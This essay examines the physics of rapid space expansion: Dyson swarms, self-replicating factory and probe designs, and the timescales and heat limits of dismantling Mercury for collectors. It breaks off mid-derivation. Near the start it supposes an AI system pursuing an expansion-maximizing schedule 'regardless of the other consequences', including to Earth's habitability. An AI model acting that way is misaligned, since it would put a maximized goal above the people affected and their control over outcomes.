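# Physical pathways of rapid cosmic expansion and their consequences for Earth's habitability

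## The question and the quantities behind it

Rapid cosmic expansion is the hypothetical spread of a technological civilization, or of machines acting for it, from its home planet to other stars and galaxies, starting within decades. A small engineering literature describes how this might happen. The usual steps are building factories that build more factories, taking a planet apart to make solar collectors, and launching large numbers of small self-copying probes. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) combined all three and concluded that humanity could, within decades, start sending probes to every galaxy it could ever reach.

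Earth gets little attention in that work. What would happen to it along the way if someone, or an AI system acting on someone's behalf, set out to begin the spread as early as possible and run it as fast as physics allows, regardless of the other consequences? Such a plan is an expansion-maximizing schedule.

Rapid expansion into space could harm Earth even if no one intended it. Machines turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, so a large enough industry on the ground would warm the whole planet. Collectors around the Sun could intercept light that now falls on Earth. A builder short of material might also want to use the planet itself, which contains several trillion trillion kilograms of rock and metal.

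The question arises from a view about value. Total utilitarians hold that an outcome is as good as the sum of the well-being in it, so settling twice as many stars, with equally good lives around each, makes the future twice as good. Armstrong and Sandberg name total utilitarians among the groups that might start an expansion on their own. Because the universe is expanding, more galaxies become unreachable as time passes, so on this view every delay looks like a permanent loss, whatever its size. Someone who cares only about maximizing this sum therefore has a reason to hurry, and Earth's habitability matters to them only where it affects the schedule or adds to the sum. The same premise can also support caution, since Armstrong and Sandberg infer from the size of the possible future that people may have a duty to protect it from risk.

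### Sunlight and human energy use

The watt is the unit of power, equal to one joule of energy per second. The Sun puts out 3.828 × 10²⁶ W (10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros), the nominal value that the International Astronomical Union, or IAU (2015), adopted so that astronomers would all convert with the same constants. At Earth's distance, each square metre facing the Sun receives 1,361 W. Earth intercepts as much sunlight as a flat disc of the same radius, about 6,378 km, which has an area of 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Multiplying that area by 1,361 W per square metre gives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W, or 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, and nearly all the rest goes into space.

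The Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that intercepts sunlight, so incoming sunlight averages 340 W per square metre of surface over day and night and all latitudes. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect roughly three tenths of it, and the Earth absorbs the rest, about 240 W per square metre.

Human energy use is tiny by comparison. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts world energy supply in 2025 above 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), up 1.7% from 2024. That averages about 1.9 × 10¹³ W over the year.

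| Quantity | Total power | Per square metre of Earth's surface | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun's output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | – | 1 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 340 W | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Sunlight absorbed by Earth | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W | 240 W | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Human energy use, 2025 | about 2 × 10¹³ W | 0.04 W | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

People use about one six-thousandth of the power Earth absorbs from the Sun, and about one part in twenty trillion of what the Sun emits. Energy use therefore has far more room to grow in space than on the ground.

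Almost all of the energy that people use ends up as heat, including the part that does useful work. In the same Energy Institute review, Phil MacDonald of the think tank Ember writes that two thirds of global energy supply currently goes to waste as heat. He means losses, such as those in engines and power stations. The remaining third also warms the surroundings after it has turned wheels or lit rooms, and the literature on very large industries uses "waste heat" for both parts. Making a machine more efficient gets more work from each joule but doesn't stop the joule from becoming heat. The exception is energy that leaves the system, as a radio beam or in the motion of a launched probe. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) applies the same rule to collectors around a star, which must radiate all the energy they consume as waste heat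 unless they send some out of the system in such a form.

### Temperature, binding energy and doublings

A planet in empty space sheds heat by radiating it, and the Stefan-Boltzmann law fixes how much it radiates at a given temperature:

P = σAT⁴

Here P is the radiated power, A the area of the surface, T its temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and σ a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W per square metre per K⁴. The formula describes a perfect emitter, and real surfaces radiate somewhat less. A planet warms or cools until it radiates as much power as it receives and produces, a state called energy balance. For Earth, 240 W per square metre gives 255 K, or −18 °C. The ground is about 33 degrees warmer because greenhouse gases trap part of the outgoing heat, and much of the radiation that escapes comes from higher, colder air.

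Because the heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, doubling the heat it must shed raises its radiating temperature by only 19%. For Earth, which radiates at 255 K, that is still an increase of 48 degrees.

Binding energy is the energy needed to pull all of a body's material apart against its own gravity. For a ball of uniform density it equals 3GM²/5R, where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass and R the radius, so at a given radius it rises with the square of the mass. Armstrong and Sandberg give 1.80 × 10³⁰ J for Mercury, which is what the Sun emits in 78 minutes. This is the minimum energy needed to dismantle the planet, and digging, refining and inefficiencies would add to it.

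A quantity that grows exponentially increases by a fixed percentage in each period, so it doubles in a fixed time. At last year's growth rate of 1.7%, world energy supply would double in 41 years. The Energy Institute reports that demand has risen sixfold over the past 75 years, which is one doubling in about 29 years. Going from present human energy use to the whole output of the Sun takes 44 doublings, or about 1,800 years at 1.7% a year and 44 years for an industry that doubles annually. After the first 13 doublings, energy use would exceed all the sunlight that Earth absorbs, so most of the growth has to happen elsewhere if Earth is to stay habitable. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so an industry with ten doublings still to go uses less than a thousandth of the Sun's power, and nearly all of the visible change comes at the end.

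### Dyson's swarm

A structure that would collect a star's whole output is called a Dyson sphere, after Freeman Dyson's short 1960 report in *Science*, *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*. Dyson wanted to tell astronomers where to look for aliens. He reasoned that a species that keeps growing runs into limits of matter and energy, which in a solar system like ours are roughly the mass of Jupiter and the light of the Sun. He then checked that using so much was not absurd. At 1% a year, growth by a factor of 10¹² takes about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would take about 10³⁷ J, which is the Sun's total output over 800 years. Spread in a shell at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter's mass would make a layer two to three metres thick, enough to live in and to hold the machinery for using the light.

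Dyson predicted that, from outside, such a system would look like a dark object with a temperature of 200 to 300 K, radiating in the infrared at wavelengths around 10 microns. This agrees with the Stefan-Boltzmann law, which gives a temperature of about 278 K for a perfect emitter that encloses the Sun at that distance and radiates outward. But Dyson wrote, "I do not argue that this is what will happen in our system."

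Dyson's word "shell" led readers to picture a solid ball around the star, and science fiction has depicted one ever since. In an interview recorded in 1998, Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, he said that a rigid structure was not quite what he had in mind and that he did not altogether approve of the name. He had already corrected the misreading within weeks of the report. *Dyson Spheres*, a review by Wright (2020), quotes the correction, in which Dyson called a solid shell "mechanically impossible" and said he meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits around the star". This arrangement is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors that orbit a star and together capture much of its light.

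Wright also explains why a solid shell fails. One reason is that it would drift. Inside a uniform hollow sphere the gravitational pulls from all sides cancel, so the star and the shell exert no net force on each other. Nothing holds the shell in place, and a small push from a comet or a planet would start it drifting slowly into the star. Sunlight would not hold it in place either, because a shell that catches all of the light receives equal pushes in every direction. Thrusters could, but they would consume propellant. By Wright's very rough estimate, a shell with Jupiter's mass and a second Jupiter one Earth-Sun distance away would use up its entire mass as propellant in about 200 years, even with the entire Sun powering the thrusters. Without large planets nearby, it could last far longer.

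Buckling is a more serious problem. An orbiting object needs no support against its star's gravity, but a rigid sphere around the star cannot orbit, because its poles stay still even if it spins. The star's gravity therefore squeezes the whole shell inward. For a wall ten metres thick with the density of water, Wright finds that the material would need a stiffness of about 10¹³ gigapascals, nine orders of magnitude beyond the stiffest material known. Making the wall thicker and less dense eventually fails too, because the shell becomes so heavy that its own gravity crushes it.

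There is one exception to the drift problem. *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable* (McInnes, 2025) shows that when two bodies orbit each other, a shell around the smaller one can keep its position under certain conditions. This result does not apply to a shell around a single star like the Sun, and a shell that keeps its position must still withstand the load.

A swarm avoids both problems. It is also useful sooner, because its first collector works on the day it reaches orbit, while a half-built shell is useless and would probably not survive. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) describes the resulting feedback, in which early collectors supply power for making later ones. This feedback allows the swarm to grow exponentially.

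The swarm's own weakness is that its members can collide. *Dust to Dust* (2026) examines what happens to such structures once their builders are gone, and concludes that a filled swarm on randomized orbits would immediately destroy itself, because its members would collide at speeds comparable to their orbital speed. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) identifies conditions under which orbiting discs remain stable without active control, and suggests stacking their orbits in parallel planes to reduce collisions. Armstrong and Sandberg treat coordination as a minor drawback because each collector has ample energy for small corrections. That seems fair for a swarm under constant control, which is the relevant case here.

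To surround a star with collectors, a builder who only wants energy needs far less material from planets than one who wants somewhere to live. Dyson's habitable layer requires about 2,000 kg per square metre. Sandberg's *Dyson Sphere FAQ* describes a "Dyson bubble" of reflecting sails that have a mass of only 0.78 grams per square metre, light enough for the pressure of sunlight alone to hold them up against the Sun's gravity. A bubble the size of Earth's orbit would need less than a thousandth of Mercury's mass.

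### What exploratory engineering can show

Nobody can build any of these things yet. The designs are exploratory engineering, which works out what known physics permits. Armstrong and Sandberg, who take the idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, rest their study on two assumptions. The first is that people can eventually do, under their own control, anything that happens in nature. By this reasoning, machines that copy themselves are possible because acorns and bacteria already do so. The second is that people can automate any task they can perform, so the size of a project stops being an obstacle.

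A study of this kind can show that a design is consistent with physics. One workable design is enough to show that the outcome is possible, and if a step has several alternatives, the design can still work when one of them fails. But these conclusions depend on the inputs. Armstrong and Sandberg name the density of dust between galaxies and the efficiency of rockets as the weakest points of their plan, and say that ten times more large dust particles would make most other galaxies hard to reach.

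The method cannot predict dates. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that automated machines could take Mercury apart in 31 years, counted from when the machines exist, but they expect self-replicating machines and AI only at some point in "the next few millennia". An earlier FAQ by Sandberg gives a few years for converting the asteroid belt and 10 to 1,000 times as long for the larger planets, which means decades to millennia. The method also cannot estimate cost or likelihood. Armstrong and Sandberg think a major government could set up a small mining operation on Mercury today, but that it would cost a lot and probably nobody will try. For the rest of the calculation, they assume a human race with a burning desire to colonize the universe.

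Dyson's design was meant to help find aliens, and Armstrong and Sandberg's was meant to help explain why nobody has seen any. If construction took 3,100 years instead of 31, it would hardly affect either argument, because both periods are very short compared with the age of a galaxy, but it would make a very large difference to people living on Earth at the time.

Other parts of the question need other evidence. Industrial data show how fast real factories and energy systems have grown. Climate and radiation models give the temperature of a planet that receives more heat or less light. Energy and mass budgets compare what a project needs with what each planet can supply. Philosophical arguments about delay concern how much would be lost through a slower start and whether saving that time could justify the damage.

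## Designs for self-replicating machines and what has been built

All the fast routes into space rely on machines that build more machines. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, recounts a 1979 exercise that shows why. A NASA working group imagined landing a 100-tonne automated plant on the Moon to make solar cells for power satellites. The plant would need 6,000 years to make the million tonnes of cells required for 500 gigawatts of capacity. If it could also copy itself, thirteen doublings would give 8,192 plants, which could make the cells in about nine months.

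A self-replicating machine is a machine or factory that makes working copies of itself from raw material and energy. An early doubt was whether the idea made sense at all. To copy itself, a machine seems to need a description of itself, but that description is part of the machine, so it must contain a description of the description, and so on without end. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a NASA summer study edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), lists this objection alongside a related one, that a machine can only make things simpler than itself.

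### Von Neumann's constructor

The mathematician John von Neumann answered both objections in the 1940s. Write φ(X) for a coded description of a machine X, on a tape for instance. His design has three parts:

- a builder, A, which reads φ(X) and builds X;
- a copier, B, which makes a second φ(X) without interpreting it;
- a controller, C, which runs the other two in turn, puts the new tape into the new machine and switches it on.

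Call the three together D, and give D the tape that describes D:

D + φ(D) → D + φ(D) and D + φ(D)

The tape describes the builder, the copier and the controller. The copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it, so the tape doesn't have to describe itself, which would lead to an infinite regress. Without the copier, the new machine would have no tape and couldn't build another. Hein and Baxter (2018) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* that a machine that builds its twin from instructions hasn't replicated unless it also copies the instructions. Living cells follow the same scheme, reading their DNA to make proteins and separately copying it for the daughter cell.

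Von Neumann described a self-replicating machine in two settings. In the first, the machine floats in a sea of spare parts, picks them up one at a time, and joins together the ones it needs, throwing back the rest. The second is an endless chessboard on which each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. In this second setting, he could prove rigorously that self-replication is possible. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes his simplest example as a box of 80 by 400 squares that drags a tail of instructions 150,000 squares long.

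The proof concerns information. Squares on a chessboard have no weight, changing them takes no energy, and there are blank ones everywhere. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes von Neumann: "There is no question of producing matter out of nothing." He also saw that the problem becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. The NASA team's example is a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) offers a formal way to separate such cases by tracking how information moves inside the system. An engineer can more simply ask how raw the machine's starting materials are.

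### A factory that grows on the Moon

In the main design from NASA's 1980 summer study, a spacecraft lands a 100-tonne "seed" on the Moon to build a factory from lunar soil. Five paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs, while mining robots strip the ground around it. Chemical plants use hydrofluoric acid to separate the soil into useful elements, and other machines cast the parts, trim them with lasers and assemble them. A roof of solar cells covers the factory, a disc that is initially 120 metres across. The team estimated that a full description of the factory would take 272 billion bits, or about 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card.

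By adding up the parts, the team estimated the seed's mass at 63 to 146 tonnes and its power demand at 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, with a nominal value of 1.7. The roof would catch about 15 megawatts of sunlight when the Sun is overhead, so cells with 15% efficiency, the figure for another design in the same study, would deliver 2.3 megawatts, enough to meet the nominal demand. Meeting the upper estimate would require cells with about 75% efficiency or a much bigger roof.

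The seed takes a year to set itself up and then makes 100 tonnes of its own components per working year, enough for one copy. Freitas and Gilbreath count two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the two-week lunar night. Their best-known claim is that after 18 working years the output could reach 4 billion tonnes a year, roughly that of all human industry at the time. Ordinary doubling would give only 13 million tonnes a year by then. The larger figure requires all existing factories to work together on each new copy, so that N factories finish it in 1/N of a year. The number of factories then multiplies by about 2.7 each working year instead of 2, which makes a 280-fold difference after 18 years. The calculation leaves out the time spent hauling parts between millions of factories.

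### A probe that copies itself at another star

Robert Freitas, who co-edited the NASA report, had already designed a self-copying starship. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls it the first quantitative engineering analysis of such a probe. The ship flies to a nearby star at 12% of the speed of light and brakes into orbit around a moon of a Jupiter-like planet. It lands about 500 tonnes of equipment, including a 443-tonne seed. The ship's fusion reactors, which nobody yet knows how to build, supply 412 megawatts.

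Over the next 500 years the seed grows into a factory of 346,000 tonnes, doubling about every 52 years. The factory then takes another 500 years to build one new ship, so the first copy is ready about a thousand years after landing. Without the factory, Freitas estimates, the seed would need 390,000 years to build a ship. A fuelled ship has a mass of 10.7 million tonnes, nearly all of it fusion fuel, which balloon-borne processing plants would have to filter from the planet's atmosphere.

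Freitas tallied the ship's materials element by element and found that the factory must dig 3,860 kilograms of rock every second, about two thirds of it for molybdenum, which makes up less than two parts per million of the rock. All the iron it needs would come from 1.3 grams of rock per second. The ship's total mass would not have revealed this difficulty. Electronics were also a problem, because he assumed that chip-making robots produce about 1,600 times less per kilogram of robot than ordinary manufacturing robots. The seed would therefore need 709 tonnes of them, more than its entire mass. His solution was to have half of the allotted robots spend 267 years building more of their own kind before switching to chips.

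The intergalactic probes proposed by Armstrong and Sandberg would carry a replicator of only 30 grams, about fifteen million times lighter than this seed. The 1980 design provides no evidence that a machine so small could work, because the design uses scaled-up versions of ordinary industrial equipment.

### Machines that copy part of themselves

*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a small spacecraft that would partly copy itself using existing or nearly existing technology. The probe would have a mass of less than 100 kilograms and run on 18 square metres of solar cells. It would collect metal dust from one kind of asteroid and a carbon-rich binder from another, mix them into a metal clay, print plates and brackets from the clay, and assemble them with a robotic arm. Each new probe would contain 47 kilograms of material from asteroids and 23 kilograms from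 Earth, which Borgue and Hein round to 70% replication. The chips, sensors, solar cells and wiring would all come from Earth, so copying would stop when the supply on board ran out. Borgue and Hein do not give a time per copy, and they say they worked out the copying process in little detail.

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, is trying to reduce the number of different parts a self-replicating machine needs. In *Are self replicating machines feasible* (2016), he argues that a replicator has to make nearly 100% of its components, along with every tool needed to make them. He proposes building as much as possible from electric motors and vacuum tubes. Motors drive drills, pumps, robot arms and 3D printers, so a printer that can print motors is close to being able to print many kinds of machines. Vacuum tubes, which were used in early computers, would provide the electronics.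 Ellery told Space.com in *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming* that making solid-state chips on the Moon would be "virtually impossible", whereas tubes need little more than nickel, tungsten, glass and an alloy called Kovar.

Tubes are much bulkier than transistors, which limits how much computing a factory can do on site. The computers in NASA's lunar seed needed about 16 billion bits of processing hardware. A factory that runs on tubes would have to use far less or be controlled by radio from Earth. Its chemistry must also be self-sufficient. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes a lunar industry that recycles all its reagents.

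| Design | Starting mass | Energy source | Share it can copy | Time per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar factory, Freitas and Gilbreath | 100 t | Sunlight, nominally 1.7 MW | All, as a goal | 1 working year |
| Starship, Freitas | 443 t seed from a ship of 10.7 million t | Fusion, 412 MW | All, as a goal | About 1,000 years for the first, then 500 |
| Asteroid probe, Borgue and Hein | Under 100 kg | Sunlight, 18 m² of cells | About 70% | No estimate |

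### The last few per cent

A self-replicating system's closure is the share of its own parts that it can make without outside supply. Freitas and Gilbreath cite earlier studies of space factories that reached 90 to 96% closure, though those factories made other products and did not copy themselves. Engineers call the parts a system cannot make "vitamin parts", after the substances a body needs in small amounts but cannot make.

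At 95% closure, the imports needed still double with each doubling of the number of factories. Suppose that a 100-tonne lunar factory makes 95% of each new factory on site and imports the other 5%, mostly chips and precision parts. The nth doubling adds 100 × 2ⁿ⁻¹ tonnes of factory, so it needs 5 × 2ⁿ⁻¹ tonnes of imports.

| Doubling | Factory mass afterwards | Imports at 95% closure | Imports at 99.9% closure |
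|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 200 t | 5 t | 0.1 t |
| 10th | 102,400 t | 2,560 t | 51 t |
| 20th | 105 million t | 2.6 million t | 52,000 t |
| All 20 together | – | 5.2 million t | 105,000 t |

If each doubling took a year and each lander carried 100 tonnes, the last year would require 72 landings a day. At the launch price that Borgue and Hein assumed in 2020, $14,000 per kilogram, launching all the imports would cost about $73 trillion, excluding the cost of the chips. Cutting the launch price or the imported share by a factor of ten would allow just over three more doublings for the same money. To keep total imports over 20 doublings below the mass of the original seed, the imported share could be no more than about one part in a million.

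The supply of imported parts also limits how fast the factory can grow. If Earth can deliver only 1,000 tonnes of parts a year, a factory with 95% closure can add at most 20,000 tonnes a year, however large it has become. Its growth is then linear rather than exponential, so it loses the main advantage of self-replication.

Importing chips makes sense for a fleet of a few dozen probes. Borgue and Hein calculate that their replicator, which makes 70% of its own mass, becomes cheaper to launch than ordinary probes after about 17 copies. Raising the share to 75% would lower that number to seven, but going on to 90% would lower it only to four, because the parts that are hardest to make are also light. An industry building a Dyson swarm, however, could keep growing only if it had enough of these parts.

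*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) reaches the same conclusion about the Moon. Within a few decades of exponential growth, the chips alone would cost too much to launch, so the lunar industry would need its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The paper proposes starting with crude equipment and advancing gradually to full closure. It predicts that, after a couple more decades of progress in robotics, robots will build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. The whole plan depends on that prediction, which the paper bases on expected improvements in robots' dexterity, vision and autonomy.

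### Existing hardware

The NASA team proposed four tests of increasing difficulty, and they still make a good yardstick:

1. A robot assembles a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy then does the same.
2. It also assembles other useful products.
3. It gets only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and has to make the parts, including those of the machines that make the parts.
4. It gets only soil and ore.

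Real machines have come closest to passing the first test. Borgue and Hein reviewed the field in 2020 and found that the only self-replicating hardware consisted of modules that join up with one another and robots that assemble copies from prefabricated parts. Because these robots are given the most difficult parts ready-made, their closure in the industrial sense is close to zero. They show that a machine can carry out the assembly sequence, but not mining, refining or parts-making.

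The third test calls for machines that make parts, and 3D printing is the main candidate. A printer on the International Space Station has made plastic components since 2016. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) lists in-flight printing of polymers and metals as a current capability, and robotic assembly on Earth as a separate one. None of these printers makes other printers. According to the paper, combining such capabilities into a system that makes a limited range of products is a credible project for the next few decades. A network that runs unattended would also have to renew its precision hardware and measuring instruments.

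The motor shown in the Space.com interview has some printed parts. Ellery expected to have a fully printed motor within months but thought the electronics would take much longer. In 2025 Ellery, Elaskri and colleagues described further work in *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Even with a perfect printed motor, someone would still have to supply its controller, the printer and refined feedstock.

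Work on the fourth test has used imitation lunar soil. *From Early Concepts to Lunar Hypertelescopes* (2026) reports that several groups have made building elements from it by heating it until the grains fuse, by microwaving it and by 3D printing. These blocks are for walls, landing pads and shielding, and they can be made without separating the soil into elements. Extracting oxygen breaks the minerals apart chemically and leaves a residue richer in metal. In *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, Metzger (2016) cites an earlier demonstration that used concentrated sunlight and carbon to release oxygen from lunar soil. Ellery describes a 72-kilogram package, planned for the lunar south pole, that was to extract water ice and make oxygen from an iron-titanium mineral. A factory would still have to separate the residue into pure metals, shape them into parts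 and then repeat the process with equipment it had made itself.

Engineers have working examples of many of the steps, but no machine that can build a copy of itself from soil, even when the chips are supplied.

### Bacteria, acorns and ore

Armstrong and Sandberg rely on the examples of acorns and bacteria, which show that a compact object can copy itself. Sceptics reply that organisms live in rich surroundings. A bacterium in broth absorbs ready-made molecules, and no living thing smelts aluminium or etches a circuit. Freitas answers that every replicator needs a stockroom, and that people still count as reproducing though they need air, water, proteins and vitamins. He is right about the meaning of the word, but his answer doesn't help an engineer who has only rock and sunlight. Plants are a better reply to the sceptics, since they live on carbon dioxide, water, light and dissolved minerals.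 But they build mainly from carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, and lunar soil has very little carbon or hydrogen. They also don't need pure metals or semiconductors.

Human industry as a whole refines ore, makes all its own machines, including the ones that make chips, and grows. Freitas used it as a model, taking the yearly material consumption of the United States, "the world's largest factory", as the recipe for his seed. But that factory covers a continent, contains hundreds of millions of people and trades with the rest of the world. The designs for space require a replicator that is small and can also refine ore. Replicators with one of these properties exist, but nobody has yet seen one with both.

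### Replication times as assumptions

A design study can show whether a plan needs something its site lacks, as Freitas's element count did for molybdenum and his productivity estimates did for chip-making. It can also show that a plan fits within a rough budget of mass and power. Full closure is much harder to establish on paper because it requires a list of every part, down to the screws and washers, with a way to make each part and each tool. The NASA team argued that closure was plausible without compiling such a list, and called its own numbers crude estimates. *Advanced automation for space missions*, a journal summary of the study, examines what technology the missions would need to become feasible by the end of the twentieth century.

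These studies are weakest on speed, which matters most to an expansion-maximizing schedule, because they set the times as targets and then worked out the machinery needed to meet them. Freitas and Gilbreath's team chose one year per copy as a trial value and then estimated the equipment required. Freitas likewise fixed his two 500-year periods in advance and solved for the size of the factory.

The more recent *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* suggests that real equipment could easily fall far short of its nominal output. It considers a set of production equipment that draws 64 kilowatts and makes 24.5 tonnes of usable parts a year under nominal conditions. If the printers run at a fifth of their nominal speed, sunlight is available 40% of the time instead of 70%, and a fifth of the parts fail inspection, output drops to 2.24 tonnes a year. Producing the mass of NASA's lunar seed would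 then take 45 years instead of four.

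## Taking Mercury apart for a Dyson swarm

Armstrong and Sandberg start where the replicator designs end, assuming that machines can mine, refine and build without people or supplies from Earth. In their plan, these machines build a Dyson swarm using only material from Mercury. The calculation is in the March 2013 preprint of their paper.

Mercury has several advantages as a source of material for a Dyson swarm. At its distance from the Sun, a square metre of collector catches about 9,000 watts, nearly seven times as much as it would near Earth. About 70% of the planet is metal, mostly iron. There is almost no air to slow a launch, and lifting a kilogram clear of the planet's gravity takes about 9 megajoules, a seventh of the energy needed on Earth.

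The idea predates the paper by Armstrong and Sandberg, who credit an unpublished analysis by Robert Bradbury. Bradbury argued about dismantling planets on mailing lists in the 1990s. His essay *Matrioshka Brains* (1999) described the star-sized computers he envisioned building from the material. He warned readers that nobody had peer-reviewed the essay and told them to cite it "only if you can convince yourself of its accuracy".

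### What the model assumes

The calculation needs only a handful of numbers:

- The seed is one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch reaches Mercury as usable power.
- A tenth of that power throws material into space, for instance with electromagnetic launchers called mass drivers. The rest goes into breaking up and refining rock, or into losses.
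- Each kilogram takes 9 megajoules to lift.
- Five years pass before the material is at work as a collector in the right orbit.
- Half of the material is fit for collectors.
- A square metre of collector has a mass of 3.92 kilograms.

Armstrong and Sandberg got the figure of 3.92 kilograms per square metre by spreading half of Mercury's mass over a sphere as wide as Mercury's orbit. In iron, that makes a sheet half a millimetre thick, which they call ample. They expect most of a real collector to be film about 0.001 millimetres thick, held up by stiffer struts. Iron film that thin has a mass of only 8 grams per square metre. The plan uses the whole planet because they assumed it would, not because the collectors need that much material.

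### The feedback loop in numbers

One square metre of collector catches 9,026 watts and delivers 3,009 of them to Mercury, where 301 go into lifting material. That is enough to lift 1,055 kilograms in a year, and the usable half makes 135 square metres of new collector. A collector therefore lifts enough raw material to replace itself in less than three days. The material then spends five years in processing and transit.

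Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. They don't print their equations. Recalculating from the list above gives about 36 years if each kilogram comes into use exactly five years after it is dug up, and about 27 if everything dug up in a five-year cycle comes into use together when the cycle ends. The table uses the 36-year version.

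| Year | Collectors at work | Power delivered to Mercury | Share of Mercury removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 km² | 3 × 10⁹ W | 0 |
| 10 | 674 km² | 2 × 10¹² W | almost 0 |
| 15 | 228,000 km² | 7 × 10¹⁴ W | almost 0 |
| 20 | 52 million km² | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ W | 0.00002% |
| 25 | 8.9 billion km² | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ W | 0.003% |
| 30 | 1.3 trillion km² | 3.9 × 10²¹ W | 0.4% |
| 35 | 166 trillion km² | 5.0 × 10²³ W | 50% |

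Nothing new comes into service for the first five years. By year 10 the machines have about a tenth of the power people use today, and by year 15 they have about 36 times today's use. After 30 years Mercury would still look intact through a telescope, with 99.6% of its mass in place, but it would be gone before the end of year 36.

Armstrong and Sandberg say that the details hardly matter as long as the loop works. For the energy figures, this is largely right. If only a hundredth of the power went into lifting instead of a tenth, the job would take 59 years instead of 36. A seed a hundred times larger would save less than five years. The processing delay matters far more:

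| Time from ore to working collector | Time to dismantle Mercury |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 2 years | 17 years |
| 5 years | 36 years |
| 10 years | 63 years |
| 20 years | 112 years |

Doubling the delay adds more time than cutting the lifting power by a factor of ten. But the five-year delay is a guess, which Armstrong and Sandberg justify only by noting that it is much longer than the 88 days Mercury takes to orbit the Sun.

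The model also does not account separately for the mines, refineries and launchers, which would have to multiply as fast as the collectors. In the later stages, the collectors double every eight and a half months. NASA's lunar factory, the most detailed design for such equipment, would take two years to copy itself. If the machinery on Mercury doubled only every two years, starting from the same launch rate, dismantling the planet would take about 93 years.

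In the final year, the launchers would throw off ten trillion tonnes of rock and metal every second, equivalent to stripping 2.5 centimetres from the planet's entire surface each second. It is unclear whether any machine could stand on that surface.

### Two objections that fail

Critics first objected that the collectors would take too long to recover the energy spent on breaking up Mercury. Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* reports a calculation by the Forbes writer Alex Knapp, made with help from the astronomer Phil Plait, that puts the recovery time at 174 years. Recovering Mercury's binding energy, 1.80 × 10³⁰ joules, in that time takes 3.3 × 10²⁰ watts, less than a millionth of the Sun's output, so the objection holds only for a very small swarm. A complete swarm that is one-third efficient would recover the same energy in about four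 hours. More importantly, the energy isn't all needed in advance, because the first collectors supply the energy for the next ones.

Another complaint, common in online discussion, is that the plan breaks the second law of thermodynamics. It starts from a true premise, that mirrors and lenses cannot make sunlight more intense than it is at the Sun's surface. Otherwise, heat could flow unaided from the Sun to something hotter, which the second law forbids. Mirrors could therefore put at most 4.7 × 10²¹ watts onto a body of Mercury's size. By the end, Armstrong and Sandberg's machines receive about 200 times as much.

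But in the preprint, the swarm's mirrors concentrate sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells, which turn it into useful work and may then beam the power elsewhere. The second law of thermodynamics requires the collector to release part of the energy as heat. Once the energy is electricity or a laser beam, the brightness limit for sunlight no longer applies. For example, solar panels on Earth can power a plasma torch hotter than the Sun's surface without violating any law of physics.

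Thermodynamics limits how much sunlight a collector can convert into work. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* identifies this limit as the Carnot efficiency, which is one minus the ratio of the collector's temperature to the Sun's. For a collector at 480 K, the limit is 92%, well above the one-third efficiency that Armstrong and Sandberg assume.

### Mercury's heat limit

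The real difficulty is that some of the power turns into heat on Mercury, which has to radiate it away.

This objection dates back to at least July 1999, when Eugene Leitl raised it on the mailing list he shared with Bradbury. He doubted that machinery on Mercury could survive even ten times the sunlight the planet already gets, let alone take the planet apart in the 11 days Bradbury had claimed. The fullest treatment is *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger thequantummilkman, who credits commenters in an earlier forum thread with some of the issues and ideas.

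The calculation uses the Stefan-Boltzmann law. Assume that every joule spent on lifting leaves one joule of heat on the planet. This is generous, since Armstrong and Sandberg spend nine joules on other things for each one that lifts. A planet with surface area A and temperature T can then put at most σAT⁴ watts into lifting, and supplying the whole binding energy E takes

t = E / (σAT⁴)

Mercury's surface is about 7.5 × 10¹³ square metres. At 1,000 K it radiates 4.2 × 10¹⁸ watts, so the job takes 13,400 years.

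That figure keeps the surface at its original size, though the planet shrinks as the machines remove it. The radiating area falls with the square of the radius. So does the energy needed to lift each kilogram, as long as the density is uniform. The two effects cancel, and the machines can lift the same mass every second from beginning to end:

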